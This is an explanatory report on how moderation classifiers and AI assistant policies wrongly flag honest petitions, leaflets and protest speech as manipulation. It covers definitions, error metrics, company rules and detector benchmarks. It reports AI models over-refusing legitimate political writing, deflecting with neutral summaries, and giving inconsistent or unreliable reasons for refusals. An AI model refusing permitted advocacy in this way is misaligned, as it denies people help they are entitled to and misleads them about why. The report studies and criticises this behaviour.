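# When safety filters mistake civic advocacy and protest speech for manipulation

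## What do safety filters look for, and what counts as a mistake?

A safety filter is any automated step that blocks, removes, demotes or refuses content. Social media platforms and AI companies use these filters against manipulation, among other things, such as fake grassroots campaigns, propaganda under a false name and covert influence operations. The same filters also process civic advocacy, which means people's lawful, non-violent efforts to win others over to a public cause, including petitions, leaflets, letters to officials and calls to protest. Filters sometimes block advocates, who can resemble manipulators because both want to change what people think and do, and both may write in anger.

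Companies automate moderation because of the volume of posts. Twitter alone gets 500 million a day, Feerst writes in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*. Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Oversight Board is an independent panel that rules on disputed content decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

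### What manipulation is

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The 2026 revision of *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most proposed definitions into three groups.

One family of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked the way people imagine. Hardly anything in real life works that way, so some philosophers broaden the idea to hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. This definition fits a network of fake accounts, but it fits nagging and guilt trips badly because the target usually knows what is going on. A still broader definition, which counts any influence that is not strictly rational, includes dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

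A second family of theories treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or guilt out of proportion to the offence, as Iago does to Othello. But peer pressure and emotional blackmail often involve no trick, so other philosophers describe manipulation as a form of pressure between rational persuasion and coercion. Their standard example is a doctor who lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. Most of them claim only that some manipulation works this way.

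The philosopher Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. For the study of filters, manipulation can be defined similarly, as influence that works by deceiving people, hiding who is speaking or exploiting a weakness. Open persuasion is then influence that does none of these. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary, only clearer and less clear cases. If Cohen is right, engineering cannot find the correct cut-off, so somebody has to choose one.

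AI researchers have mostly worked from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as a harmful subset of persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives emotional framing as an example of how influence can escape scrutiny. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that the bypassing test misses some real manipulation, such as charm, and includes influence that is not manipulative. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice, since many conversations mix the two.

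The mention of emotional framing matters here because very few protest leaflets do without it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, thinks an emotional appeal is not manipulative in itself. Many of Churchill's wartime speeches aimed to stir the emotions, and it would be odd to call them manipulative for that reason, or to say the same of evoking sympathy for the disadvantaged. Noggle reports a test from the political theorist Keith Dowding that separates honest appeals from dishonest ones. The speaker must really feel the emotion, and it must be aroused in the audience by the same thing that aroused it in the speaker. A politician who privately fears that immigrants will vote for the other party, but tells voters to fear them as criminals, fails the test. The test is harder to apply when a text has many authors, as petitions often do, because it is unclear whose sincerity should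 count.

Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, argues that anger can be apt, meaning a fitting response to how things are, whether or not it does any good. On her account, the angry person must know of a real moral violation, be motivated by it, and feel anger in proportion to it. Martha Nussbaum argues that anger is never apt because it contains a wish for revenge. Srinivasan replies that people who are angry with a friend often want only for the friend to recognise the wrong.

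Suppose a leaflet says that a landlord cut off the heating in January, that two tenants ended up in hospital, and that everyone should be furious and come to the town hall on Saturday. The leaflet is open persuasion if the story is true, because the anger is then justified, but it is manipulation if the writer invented the hospital stays. A program that reads only the words can't distinguish these cases, because the wording is the same in both.

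### Three kinds of filter

A classifier is a program that gives a text or an account a score for belonging to some category. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) says that the company's engineers first build general models that can analyse text or recognise what is in a photo, and other teams then build narrower classifiers on top, such as one that predicts whether a post is hate speech. Someone then has to set a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. In an example from Feerst, a platform could block an image automatically when the model's confidence that it breaks a rule is above 95 percent, or send the image to a human moderator.

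Meta calls its approach to moderation "remove, reduce and inform". A reduced post stays up but reaches fewer people, which its author may never notice. Removal is more visible. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes a case from January 2025, when an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem spread over eight images that attacked the government and called on readers to protest. A day later, Meta's automated system flagged the second image, which contained two slurs for gay men and trans women, and sent it to a moderator who could not see the other seven. Meta removed the image and put a strike, a mark that can lead to penalties, on the user's account. A second reviewer rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored the image only after the Board had taken up the case.

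A different kind of filter scores how accounts behave. Gleicher (2019), then Meta's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what covert campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable political talk if it came from authentic accounts. The deception is about who is posting, so Meta looks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that act together while deceiving others about who they are. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* describes enforcement as "agnostic of content or ideology". Feerst's clues for tracking a disinformation campaign include the age of the accounts, where their users log in from, whether a profile picture appears elsewhere on the web, and the pattern of connections between groups.

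This filter acts on accounts, pages and groups, so an organiser can lose far more than one post if it makes a mistake. Under the policy Gleicher announced, Meta could respond to lesser inauthentic behaviour with a warning, lower ranking, a temporary restriction or removal. It would remove every account directly involved in a domestic campaign built around fake accounts, including authentic ones.

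AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini filter earlier, before the leaflet exists. When a user asks for a text, the model either writes it or declines. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of ten models in March 2026, lists the ways a company can shape that reply: choosing the training data, training the model, fine-tuning it later, giving it standing instructions, and running extra automatic checks when someone uses it. An outsider who sees a refusal cannot tell which of these caused it.

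Some refusals in that test were short and gave no reason, while others cited law, policy or safety. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and pointed to the country's laws against insulting the monarchy. Such explanations are not reliable. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles III. Models can also deflect, which means withholding the help without openly refusing, for instance by offering a neutral summary of the dispute to someone who asked for a leaflet. Researchers call the refusal of a legitimate request over-refusal.

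### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a platform runs a manipulation filter over 1,000 posts, and someone knows which of them are manipulative. The counts below are invented.

| | Filter flags the post | Filter leaves the post alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 manipulative posts | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| 900 honest posts | 40 false positives | 860 true negatives |

Recall is the share of manipulative posts that the filter catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are manipulative, here 80 out of 120, or about 67 percent. The other 40 flagged posts are false positives, meaning honest posts that break no rule. They make up about 4 percent of all honest posts and a third of all flagged posts, so a company could accurately quote the first figure and its critics the second.

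A higher threshold changes the balance. Perhaps the filter now flags only 50 of the manipulative posts and 10 of the honest ones. Precision rises to 83 percent and recall falls to 50 percent, so fewer advocates lose their posts and more fake campaigns get through. (Precision also depends on how rare manipulation is among the posts.)

Companies often publish figures that measure neither recall nor precision. Feerst quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling the US Congress in March 2021 that AI performed more than 95 percent of Facebook's hate speech takedowns. That figure doesn't measure how much hate speech stayed up or how many of the removals were wrong.

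### When the rule is the problem

Imagine residents of a small town start a petition to save their only clinic. It reads, "The council hid the safety report from us. Sign before Friday or we lose the clinic." The residents sign with their own names, the deadline is real, and the council did hide the report.

One platform forbids campaigns that deceive people about the facts or about who is speaking. Its classifier was trained on old fake campaigns, many of which paired an accusation with a deadline, and it removes the petition. This is a false positive because the petition breaks no rule. Better training examples might prevent the error, and a careful reviewer could reverse it on appeal.

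On another platform, the rule forbids any post that uses fear or urgency to push people into political action. The petition does that, so removing it is correct enforcement. A perfect classifier would remove it every time, and an appeal would fail. The platform would count the removal as a true positive, which would raise the classifier's measured precision. The rule is over-broad because its wording forbids legitimate speech, so only changing the wording would help.

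A removal can fit a platform's rule and still be overturned. In May 2021 a regional news outlet in Colombia shared a video of marchers chanting against the country's president, in which they used a homophobic slur once. Facebook removed the post after human review. In *Colombia protests*, the Oversight Board agreed that the removal fitted the hate speech rule on its face, but overturned it. Facebook had an allowance for newsworthy posts that break a rule, but it applied only if the first moderators passed the post up to the policy team, and they had not. Facebook argued that the public interest in the video did not outweigh the harm of the slur.

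An auditor applying the slur rule would record that removal as correct. The Oversight Board also applies international human rights law, which requires a restriction on speech to be clear, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The removal was wrong by that standard, partly because it hid political protest at an important moment. The rule was also not clear enough, because Facebook did not publish its list of slurs. The decision on the Argentine poem was a mistake by either standard, because Meta's rule allows slurs when they are used in a condemning or empowering way.

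Feerst warns against confusing a subjectivity problem with an accuracy problem. A programmer can measure and reduce the error rate of software that tells photos of dogs from photos of muffins, because people agree on which is which. People disagree about what hate speech is, and the philosophers' disagreement about manipulation suggests that it is no easier to define.

Any published error rate therefore needs scrutiny. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta said in November 2026 that its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human moderators, while employees complained of frequent wrongful removals. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company checks such systems against its most experienced reviewers, who apply Meta's rules. A removal like the Colombian one could well count as correct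 by that standard. The Oversight Board measured the ten AI models against human rights law, so a refusal that fully complied with company policy could still count against the model.

Few studies measure wrongful flags for manipulation. Most look at spam (bulk or repetitive posting), misinformation (false claims), hate (attacks on people for traits such as religion or sexual orientation) or incitement (calls to violence), and the studies of AI assistants mostly count refusals. A text can fit one of these labels without fitting the others. The Colombian chant broke a hate speech rule, but the marchers weren't hiding anything or deceiving anyone. A covert campaign that posts only true statements is manipulation, but a misinformation filter would be correct not to flag it because its claims are true.

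Pooling the figures would therefore average different kinds of measurements. The denominators also differ. One study reports the share of removals that a platform later reversed, another the share of honest posts that a classifier flagged, and another the share of prompts that a model refused. To get an error rate from a refusal rate, somebody must first judge which of the requests were legitimate.

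## Which company rules reach ordinary advocacy?

The following four examples of advocacy are honest, signed and openly persuasive. A resident writes to the town council to ask for a pedestrian crossing. The tenants of a cold apartment block start a petition for a local law on minimum heating. A flyer calls people to the town hall on Saturday to protest against rising rents. A neighbourhood group sends 500 emails in favour of a ballot measure (a proposal that voters decide directly), each adapted to its recipient.

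OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has two sets of rules that could affect ordinary advocacy. Its *Usage policies* (2026) bind the people who use its products. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how its models should behave, includes a rule against the targeted manipulation of political views. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to ban all lobbying and campaign content, but its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a narrower ban. The results below follow from a literal reading of these rules.

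| | OpenAI's usage policies | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic's policy since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the council | Not campaigning, but possibly lobbying | Allowed, with some doubt if it is tailored to one councillor | Allowed |
| Tenants' petition | Not campaigning, but possibly lobbying | Allowed | Allowed |
| Protest flyer | Allowed, unless it is mass messaging about a candidate, party or ballot measure | Allowed for the general public, doubtful for one age group | Allowed |
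| 500 personalised emails | Forbidden | Forbidden if tailored to voters' traits | Probably forbidden as voter targeting |

### Campaigning at scale

OpenAI's usage policies forbid "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". They list this ban alongside bans on fraud, spam and academic dishonesty, under a general rule against manipulating or deceiving people. OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning more narrowly, as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that directly or implicitly advocates for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

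On that definition, the letter and the petition are not campaigning, since neither concerns an election. The flyer probably isn't either. That is less clear if the flyer attacks a mayor who is up for re-election the following week, because that could be implied advocacy. The answer would then depend on whether a flyer counts as "scaled". OpenAI gives no number, but tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution. One flyer that volunteers photocopy doesn't sound like such a workflow, although the list of forbidden output also includes posts and comments, with no minimum quantity.

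The 500 emails clearly break OpenAI's rule. It forbids campaign emails and texts, and it forbids individualised or segmented messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". It also forbids using OpenAI's products to work out which voter should get which message. These limits apply to every user, from a presidential campaign to a dozen neighbours with no budget.

The same neighbours could ask ChatGPT for a speech in favour of the measure, provided that a person delivers it. They could also brainstorm slogans, summarise polling for their own use and plan the logistics of a rally. Whether a request is allowed depends mostly on how the words will reach the public. Some forbidden items, such as fake testimonials and fake voter letters, are deceptive and count as manipulation on any definition. But the ban on campaign emails also covers true ones signed by their senders, and to that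 extent the rule is too broad.

The term "demobilization" raises a smaller problem. OpenAI promises in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to act against people who use its tools to discourage participation in elections. Lying about the date of the vote would be an obvious case. An opposition movement that openly calls for a boycott of an election it believes is rigged also discourages voting, and election boycotts are an old form of protest. Neither the usage policies nor the help article defines "demobilization", so the movement could not tell whether its call for a boycott was prohibited.

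### Lobbying has no definition

OpenAI doesn't define lobbying in either document. This affects the two most ordinary of the four cases, the letter and the petition, because both are meant to influence public officials, which is roughly what lobbying means in everyday speech.

The law has no single definition of lobbying. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires people who are paid to lobby for a client to register, so a resident who writes about a crossing is not a lobbyist. The Internal Revenue Service, which limits how much lobbying charities may do, uses a much wider definition. It counts contacting legislators, or urging the public to contact them, to support or oppose legislation, including the acts of local councils. Under this definition, a charity that organised the tenants' petition for a heating law would be lobbying.

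OpenAI probably doesn't mean to stop anyone from writing to the council. The help article includes advocates among the people who may use its products for "responsible, human-directed work", and the company's election page lists everyday writing and translation among the permitted tasks for campaigns. Still, users have to infer this, and they can lose their accounts for a breach. People cannot check their conduct against a ban on an undefined activity, much as they could not check it against Facebook's unpublished list of slurs in the Colombian case.

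### Messages aimed at somebody in particular

The Model Spec rule depends on the intended audience, not the quantity of content. In the October 2025 version, the model must not produce content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". The model may produce political content on any topic for a broad or unspecified audience, as long as the content does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. OpenAI placed this rule at the "root" level, the highest in the document, so neither users nor companies that build apps on the model can switch it off.

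OpenAI gives examples of what its rule allows and forbids. It allows a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice. It forbids a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. That ban is easy to accept because the letter would exploit a weakness. But OpenAI also forbids a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, a request that picks an audience without involving a lie or a weakness. OpenAI's commentary describes the rule as a restriction on messages targeted at specific audiences, so "manipulate" here nearly means "persuade a chosen group".

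Advocates nearly always choose an audience. If the resident addresses the letter to the councillor who chairs the roads committee and mentions the councillor's vote last year for a crossing near the school, the letter is political persuasion tailored to one individual. A sensible reader would allow it, since giving an official relevant reasons isn't manipulation. It is less certain that a model would draw the same distinction, because the commentary and several of the examples treat targeting itself as the offence.

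The example closest to a protest flyer is a request for social media posts that stir anti-government sentiment among 18- to 25-year-olds in Great Britain by emphasising their economic anxieties. The model is supposed to decline and offer posts about personal finance and the UK economy for a broad audience. A students' union that wants young people to join a march against rising rents might describe its plan in similar, though perhaps less blunt, terms. The alternative posts would be useless to the union because they leave out the politics.

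The Spec does treat needless refusal as a fault. In one example, a 41-year-old father says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should not tailor its persuasion to him, since anyone could then get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to influence. But refusing outright would also violate the Spec. The approved reply gives him information on the issues he mentioned and the general arguments for the other candidate.

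OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. The "red-line principles" at the front did not change, and they include a promise not to let the models be used for targeted or scaled manipulation, or for eroding participation in civic processes. The worked examples above show how OpenAI applied its rule until October 2026, and some may not appear in the new version.

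### Anthropic's narrower ban

Anthropic says it broadly prohibited all types of lobbying or campaign content until September 2025. All four cases would have been at risk of being blocked under that policy. The company explained that nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes. Users then told it that the blanket ban had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing.

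Since 15 September 2025 Anthropic has instead prohibited uses that are "deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or involve voter and campaign targeting". The letter, the petition and the flyer are honest and don't target voters, so they should be allowed. The emails are probably still prohibited because each one is adapted to a particular voter. Anthropic presents the change as a way to enable legitimate political discourse, which counts against reading "disruptive" broadly enough to cover organising a loud rally outside a council meeting.

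This wording is closer to the definition of manipulation than OpenAI's is, but it may not be easier to apply. A company can see that an account has produced 500 campaign emails without judging whether any of them is true, but to enforce a ban on deception it has to know facts that the text alone does not reveal. Anthropic's change therefore removes an over-broad rule but leaves more room for false positives. Advocates are still better off, because they can appeal a false positive by showing that they told the truth.

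### Why OpenAI keeps the broad rule

OpenAI describes its limits as temporary, meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The company says on its election page that norms for using AI in politics are still being worked out. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind Firefox, quotes an earlier explanation in which OpenAI said it was still studying how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion and would not allow applications for campaigning and lobbying until it knew more.

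OpenAI has since come to rely more on the ban. In April 2025, it said that it would stop assessing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people (Fortune, 2025). It would instead handle that risk through its terms of service, including the restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring use after release. A company that relies on its terms has a reason to write them broadly. If the models turn out to be very persuasive, a narrow ban on deception would not stop a well-funded campaign from sending a different, truthful message to each of ten million voters. That is a serious worry if only one side can afford it, though it will not convince people who see no harm in truthful persuasion.

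However, the rule is hard on small groups like the neighbours, who can't pay copywriters to adapt their emails as a national campaign can. OpenAI writes that AI could bring more people into civic life across languages and levels of education. A tenants' group whose members speak four languages would benefit, for example. The company permits translation. It can also grant exceptions to specific partners, but it considers them case by case and may require written terms, which is more than most volunteer groups will attempt for a single vote.

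A volume limit could address part of the concern while restricting such groups less. It might allow a few hundred messages from an identified local organisation but forbid a few million. OpenAI's article makes no such allowance.

### European law and the end of political ads

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulation much more narrowly than either company's policy does. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also materially distort people's behaviour, or be meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. The European Commission's guidelines, also published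 in February 2025, leave lawful persuasion outside the ban.

None of the four cases comes close to what Article 5 prohibits. Even the 500 emails, which OpenAI forbids, use no deceptive technique and cause no significant harm. A company that refuses to help with them in Europe is applying its own policy and cannot cite Article 5 as the reason.

Advertising law has had a larger effect on advocates. A separate EU regulation, which took full effect in October 2025, requires political ads to carry a label showing who paid for them and restricts the use of personal data to target them. It covers messages designed to influence legislation as well as election ads. The regulation permits ads that meet these conditions, but Google and Meta decided to stop selling political ads in the EU. Meta, which called the requirements unworkable, also stopped selling ads on social issues there.

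Meta's social issues category covers health, immigration, civil rights and the environment, which many charities exist to work on. A refugee charity could still post on Facebook for free, but it could no longer buy an ad to reach people who did not already follow it. The tenants could post their petition but not pay to promote it. This probably hurts new groups most, since established charities have followers and press contacts. In these cases, honest advocates lose a way to reach people because two companies found the rules for political ads too burdensome, not because a filter misread anything. OpenAI also refuses political ads on its platform.

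### From the rule to the reply

Users cannot tell from a usage policy what a model will refuse. During a US election campaign, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary paid ChatGPT subscription to test whether ChatGPT would write personalised campaign ads, which OpenAI's policy prohibited. In about five minutes, it had produced ads for several types of voter. The researchers concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing its rules.

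OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives a partial explanation. Some breaches of the usage policies, such as spam, depend on how people use the text, so the company deals with them mainly outside the model. The same reasoning applies to the neighbours' emails. A request for one email supporting the ballot measure looks like ordinary persuasion, so the model would have no reason to decline it. Only someone monitoring the account would see 500 of them. The neighbours might get all the text they asked for and then lose their account, though they could appeal.

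In 2023, Futurism's *This is what it took?* described what was then the first known case of OpenAI policing how another company advertised its technology. The case concerned a political use, and OpenAI was already working on a classifier to flag such uses of ChatGPT. Such a classifier can wrongly flag advocates even when the policy is clear and the model has helped them.

Models can also refuse what the rules permit. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior, and acknowledges that current models don't fully meet it. Training may lag behind a new rule, or a model may learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then mishandle an unfamiliar request.

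*SpecEval* (2025) tried to measure how closely 16 models from six companies follow such documents, mainly by having a company's own model judge the replies against that company's published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's Spec 79 percent of the time on average, and did worse on the rule against political manipulation. That lower score could reflect too much willingness to help or too many refusals, because the Spec is violated both by writing a targeted message and by refusing a request that the rule allows.

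## Why does an angry or urgent appeal look like manipulation to a classifier?

Anger and urgency are easy to detect from a text's wording, but the wording often doesn't reveal deceit, as with the leaflet about the landlord who cut off the heating.

People build a classifier by defining a category, asking annotators to label examples, training a model to reproduce those labels, and setting a threshold. Any of these steps can lead the classifier to flag honest advocacy. The best-documented examples are detectors of propaganda and persuasion techniques, a broader category than manipulation. Commercial moderation services mostly look for hate speech, and some recent studies ask language models about manipulation directly.

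### Defining the category

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which research teams wrote programs to detect propaganda. The organisers started from a 1938 definition of propaganda. It covers any opinion or action that people express deliberately to influence others towards predetermined ends, so every petition would count. They found the concept too broad for marking passages in a text and had annotators look for 14 techniques instead, including loaded language (emotionally charged words), name calling, slogans, repetition and appeals to fear.

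The annotation project included only techniques that a reader can judge from the article itself. This excluded card stacking, the one-sided selection of evidence, because an annotator would have to compare several sources to notice it. The limit was sensible for annotation, but it kept the emotional techniques and dropped one of the more deceptive ones. The definition of an appeal to fear covers instilling anxiety or panic about an alternative, whether or not the danger is real.

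The 2023 competition extended the list to 23 techniques in six groups. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) added appeal to pity and false equivalence, for a total of 25. The "Call" group matters most for protest. It contains slogans, conversation killers (stock phrases that cut a discussion short) and appeal to time, which is the argument that the moment for action has come. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes the group as text that is not an argument but an encouragement to act or think in a particular way, which includes an invitation to a march.

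Some of the definitions explicitly disregard truth. Questioning an opponent's reputation counts as a technique even if the accusation is true. Appeal to authority includes citing either a bogus expert or a genuine one, even though citing a genuine expert is not a fallacy according to the definition.

### One leaflet, several labels

Suppose residents hand out this leaflet, signed with their own names: "Enough is enough. They are closing our clinic. March with us Saturday, before it is too late." The council has announced the closure and will vote on it next week. The leaflet is open persuasion because it doesn't deceive anyone, conceal who is behind it or exploit a weakness. The table shows the result of applying the 25 definitions to it by hand.

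| Words | Likely label | Why the label fits | What would make the words manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enough is enough." | Slogan, perhaps conversation killer | A short, striking stock phrase | A hired writer is faking the anger |
| "They are closing our clinic." | Probably none | A plain statement of fact | The council has no such plan |
| "March with us Saturday" | None of its own, though it suits the "Call" group | It encourages people to act | "Us" is a company that wants the building |
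| "before it is too late." | Appeal to time, appeal to fear | It warns of a loss and makes timing part of the argument | The writers know that the vote is a year away |

The leaflet has 17 words and gets three fairly clear labels. A strict annotator could add a fourth, false dilemma, if the leaflet seems to imply that only a march can save the clinic. The leaflet's honesty depends mostly on the sentence about the closure, which probably gets no label. If the residents had invented the closure, the wording and the labels would be the same.

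None of the facts in the last column appears in the leaflet, so a more capable model could not find them by reading it more carefully. It would have to look up the council's agenda or examine the accounts that spread the leaflet, which requires a different kind of filter.

The residents could avoid the labels by writing, "The council plans to close the clinic. Residents will march on Saturday." This version gives the same two facts but would probably bring fewer people to the march.

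### What the annotators mark

Six professional annotators labelled the 2020 data, 536 news articles from 13 outlets that a media-rating organisation had classed as propaganda and 36 that it had not. Two annotators read each article separately, then settled their differences with a third person. Although they were trained and had the definitions in front of them, annotators often disagreed about where a technique occurred. Agreement between individual annotators and the final labels averaged about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. In a pilot, a relatively large number of the passages were spotted by only one annotator.

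The source of the training examples matters too. A model trained on news articles learns what emotive language looks like in journalism, where reporters rarely tell readers to march on Saturday. It has little chance to learn that such a sentence is normal in a leaflet.

Parliamentary speeches are closer to advocacy, and the techniques are common in them. In the 2026 corpus, Piskorski and colleagues report at least one technique in 50 percent of sentences from Bulgarian parliamentary debates and 46 percent of those from Polish ones. For Russian posts on the messaging platform Telegram, the figure was 59 percent. A platform that removed every such sentence as manipulation would delete about half of the sentences in these parliamentary debates.

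The annotators had most trouble with techniques that resemble everyday reasoning, such as false equivalence, deliberate vagueness and changing the subject. Slogans and emotive words were not among the hard cases. The labels are therefore probably more complete for openly emotional language than for less obvious techniques, and a model trained on those labels will have the same imbalance.

The techniques also differ greatly in how often they occur. Loaded language made up 22 percent of the examples in the 2023 training data, according to *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024). Appeal to fear made up 5 percent and slogans 3 percent. The study left out every technique below 2 percent, including appeal to time. Models are therefore trained on many examples of emotive words but very few of deadlines.

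### Training and the threshold

During training, a model learns to use whatever features of a text predict the annotators' labels, including emotional intensity. *SocCogCom at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) combined a language model with scores for the strength of emotion in a sentence. Results in this field are usually reported as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either of them is low. The system's F1 was 0.32 for appeals to fear, against 0.04 for the organisers' baseline, and 0.41 for slogans, against zero. The paper attributed part of the system's success to the emotion scores, but how large a part is unclear, because the baseline used only the length of the passage and almost any language model would have beaten it.

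A team in the 2025 competition went further and had GPT-4 rewrite training texts in a neutral style while keeping their meaning, so that the detector could learn to separate persuasive style from content. Its system came first in Bulgarian and Croatian. With this method, the clinic's leaflet and its flat two-sentence version would count as opposite examples, even though they report the same closure and march. The method is good for detecting style, but it doesn't teach the model to judge whether a text is honest.

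Someone also has to choose how high a probability must be before the detector reports a technique. The 2025 organisers' baseline reported every technique to which it gave a probability above 0.3. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) required at least 0.9 to limit false positives. If a detector gave the leaflet 0.6 for appeal to fear, it would label the leaflet only under the lower threshold.

### Finding a technique and naming it

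In 2020, the best system scored 0.52 at finding passages that contained a technique. The best score for naming the technique in a passage known to contain one was 0.62.

By 2025 programs had become good at a simpler version of the first task, deciding whether a paragraph contained any technique. Piskorski and colleagues report best scores between 0.86 and 0.96 in five Slavic languages. These scores are inflated because techniques are so common. In the Russian test set, 444 of 590 paragraphs contained at least one, so a program that flagged every paragraph would have scored about 0.86. The best system scored 0.87. In Polish, flagging everything would have scored about 0.78 and the best systems reached 0.90, so there the programs had clearly learned something.

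No team scored above 0.5 at naming the technique in any language, and the organisers judged performance "still below usable levels" even for the easier techniques.

The results from 2026 are mixed. Piskorski and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, assign sentences from their new corpus to the six broad groups. The best overall score was 0.40. On deciding only whether a sentence belonged to the "Call" group, no model scored above 0.27. Current models are well ahead of all five and would probably do better. The detector in *When Agents Persuade* covered just six techniques and scored 0.82 on whole sentences, but an early version that marked the exact phrase scored only 0.30.

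*Unmasking Propaganda* (October 2026) compared language models and found large differences between them. On loaded language, a Claude Sonnet model scored 0.89 and the much older GPT-3.5 scored 0.49. The study treats the absence of a propaganda technique as the positive class, so its 27 percent "false negatives" appear to be passages that the model flagged even though they lacked the technique, and its 38 percent "false positives" appear to be techniques that the model missed.

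A moderator can therefore put some trust in a detector's finding that a text contains persuasion, but much less in its label for the kind of persuasion. For the clinic leaflet, the label would be more useful than the finding, since the residents would readily admit that they are trying to persuade people.

### What commercial filters get wrong

Websites that don't build their own classifier can send each comment to a commercial service for scoring. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The audit tested hate speech detection, so its error rates don't measure how often the services wrongly flag text as manipulation. But it shows how commercial text classifiers handle heated language, and few other studies have compared several services.

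The researchers used four collections of texts that people had already labelled, half as hateful and half as not hateful. The table gives each service's false positive rate, the share of non-hateful texts it flagged.

| Service | Civil Comments (long comments) | HateXplain (short, explicit posts) | SBIC (implied prejudice) | ToxiGen (partly AI-written, implied prejudice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
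| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9% | 5.6% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw unit) | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

Every service did worst on HateXplain. Short posts with strong words give a classifier little context, and so do protest slogans. A service that rarely flags harmless text can also miss much of the hateful text. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless ToxiGen texts but missed 75 percent of the hateful ones.

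These percentages are not a reliable guide to ordinary political posts, because the harmless texts in such collections often closely resemble hate speech and are harder to classify than most of what people write. The services may also have changed since 2024, although the researchers got consistent results when they repeated their first two experiments that summer.

To find out why the services made mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues hid individual words in the misclassified texts and measured how the score changed. Words for minority groups often caused false positives, and so did some ordinary political words. "Coward" was among the five words that contributed most to the false positives of both Amazon and Perspective on HateXplain. "Traitor" was on OpenAI's list and "tax" was on Google's. The clinic leaflet contains none of these words and might well pass. A version that called the mayor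 a coward and a traitor would be more likely to be flagged, even though insulting a mayor is not hate speech.

Pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" also helped hateful texts get past the classifier, so a writer who expresses prejudice politely has an advantage over an honest one who is furious.

The researchers also read 928 false positives. Depending on the service, between 6 and 9 percent were counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech and often repeat its words to do so. Between 9 and 35 percent were descriptive statements, which merely report something. The counter-speech figure is a share of the sampled mistakes, not the rate at which the services flag counter-speech, which would depend on how much they left alone. The researchers judged 2 to 13 percent of the flagged texts to be hateful after all, so some of the labels used to count false positives were wrong.

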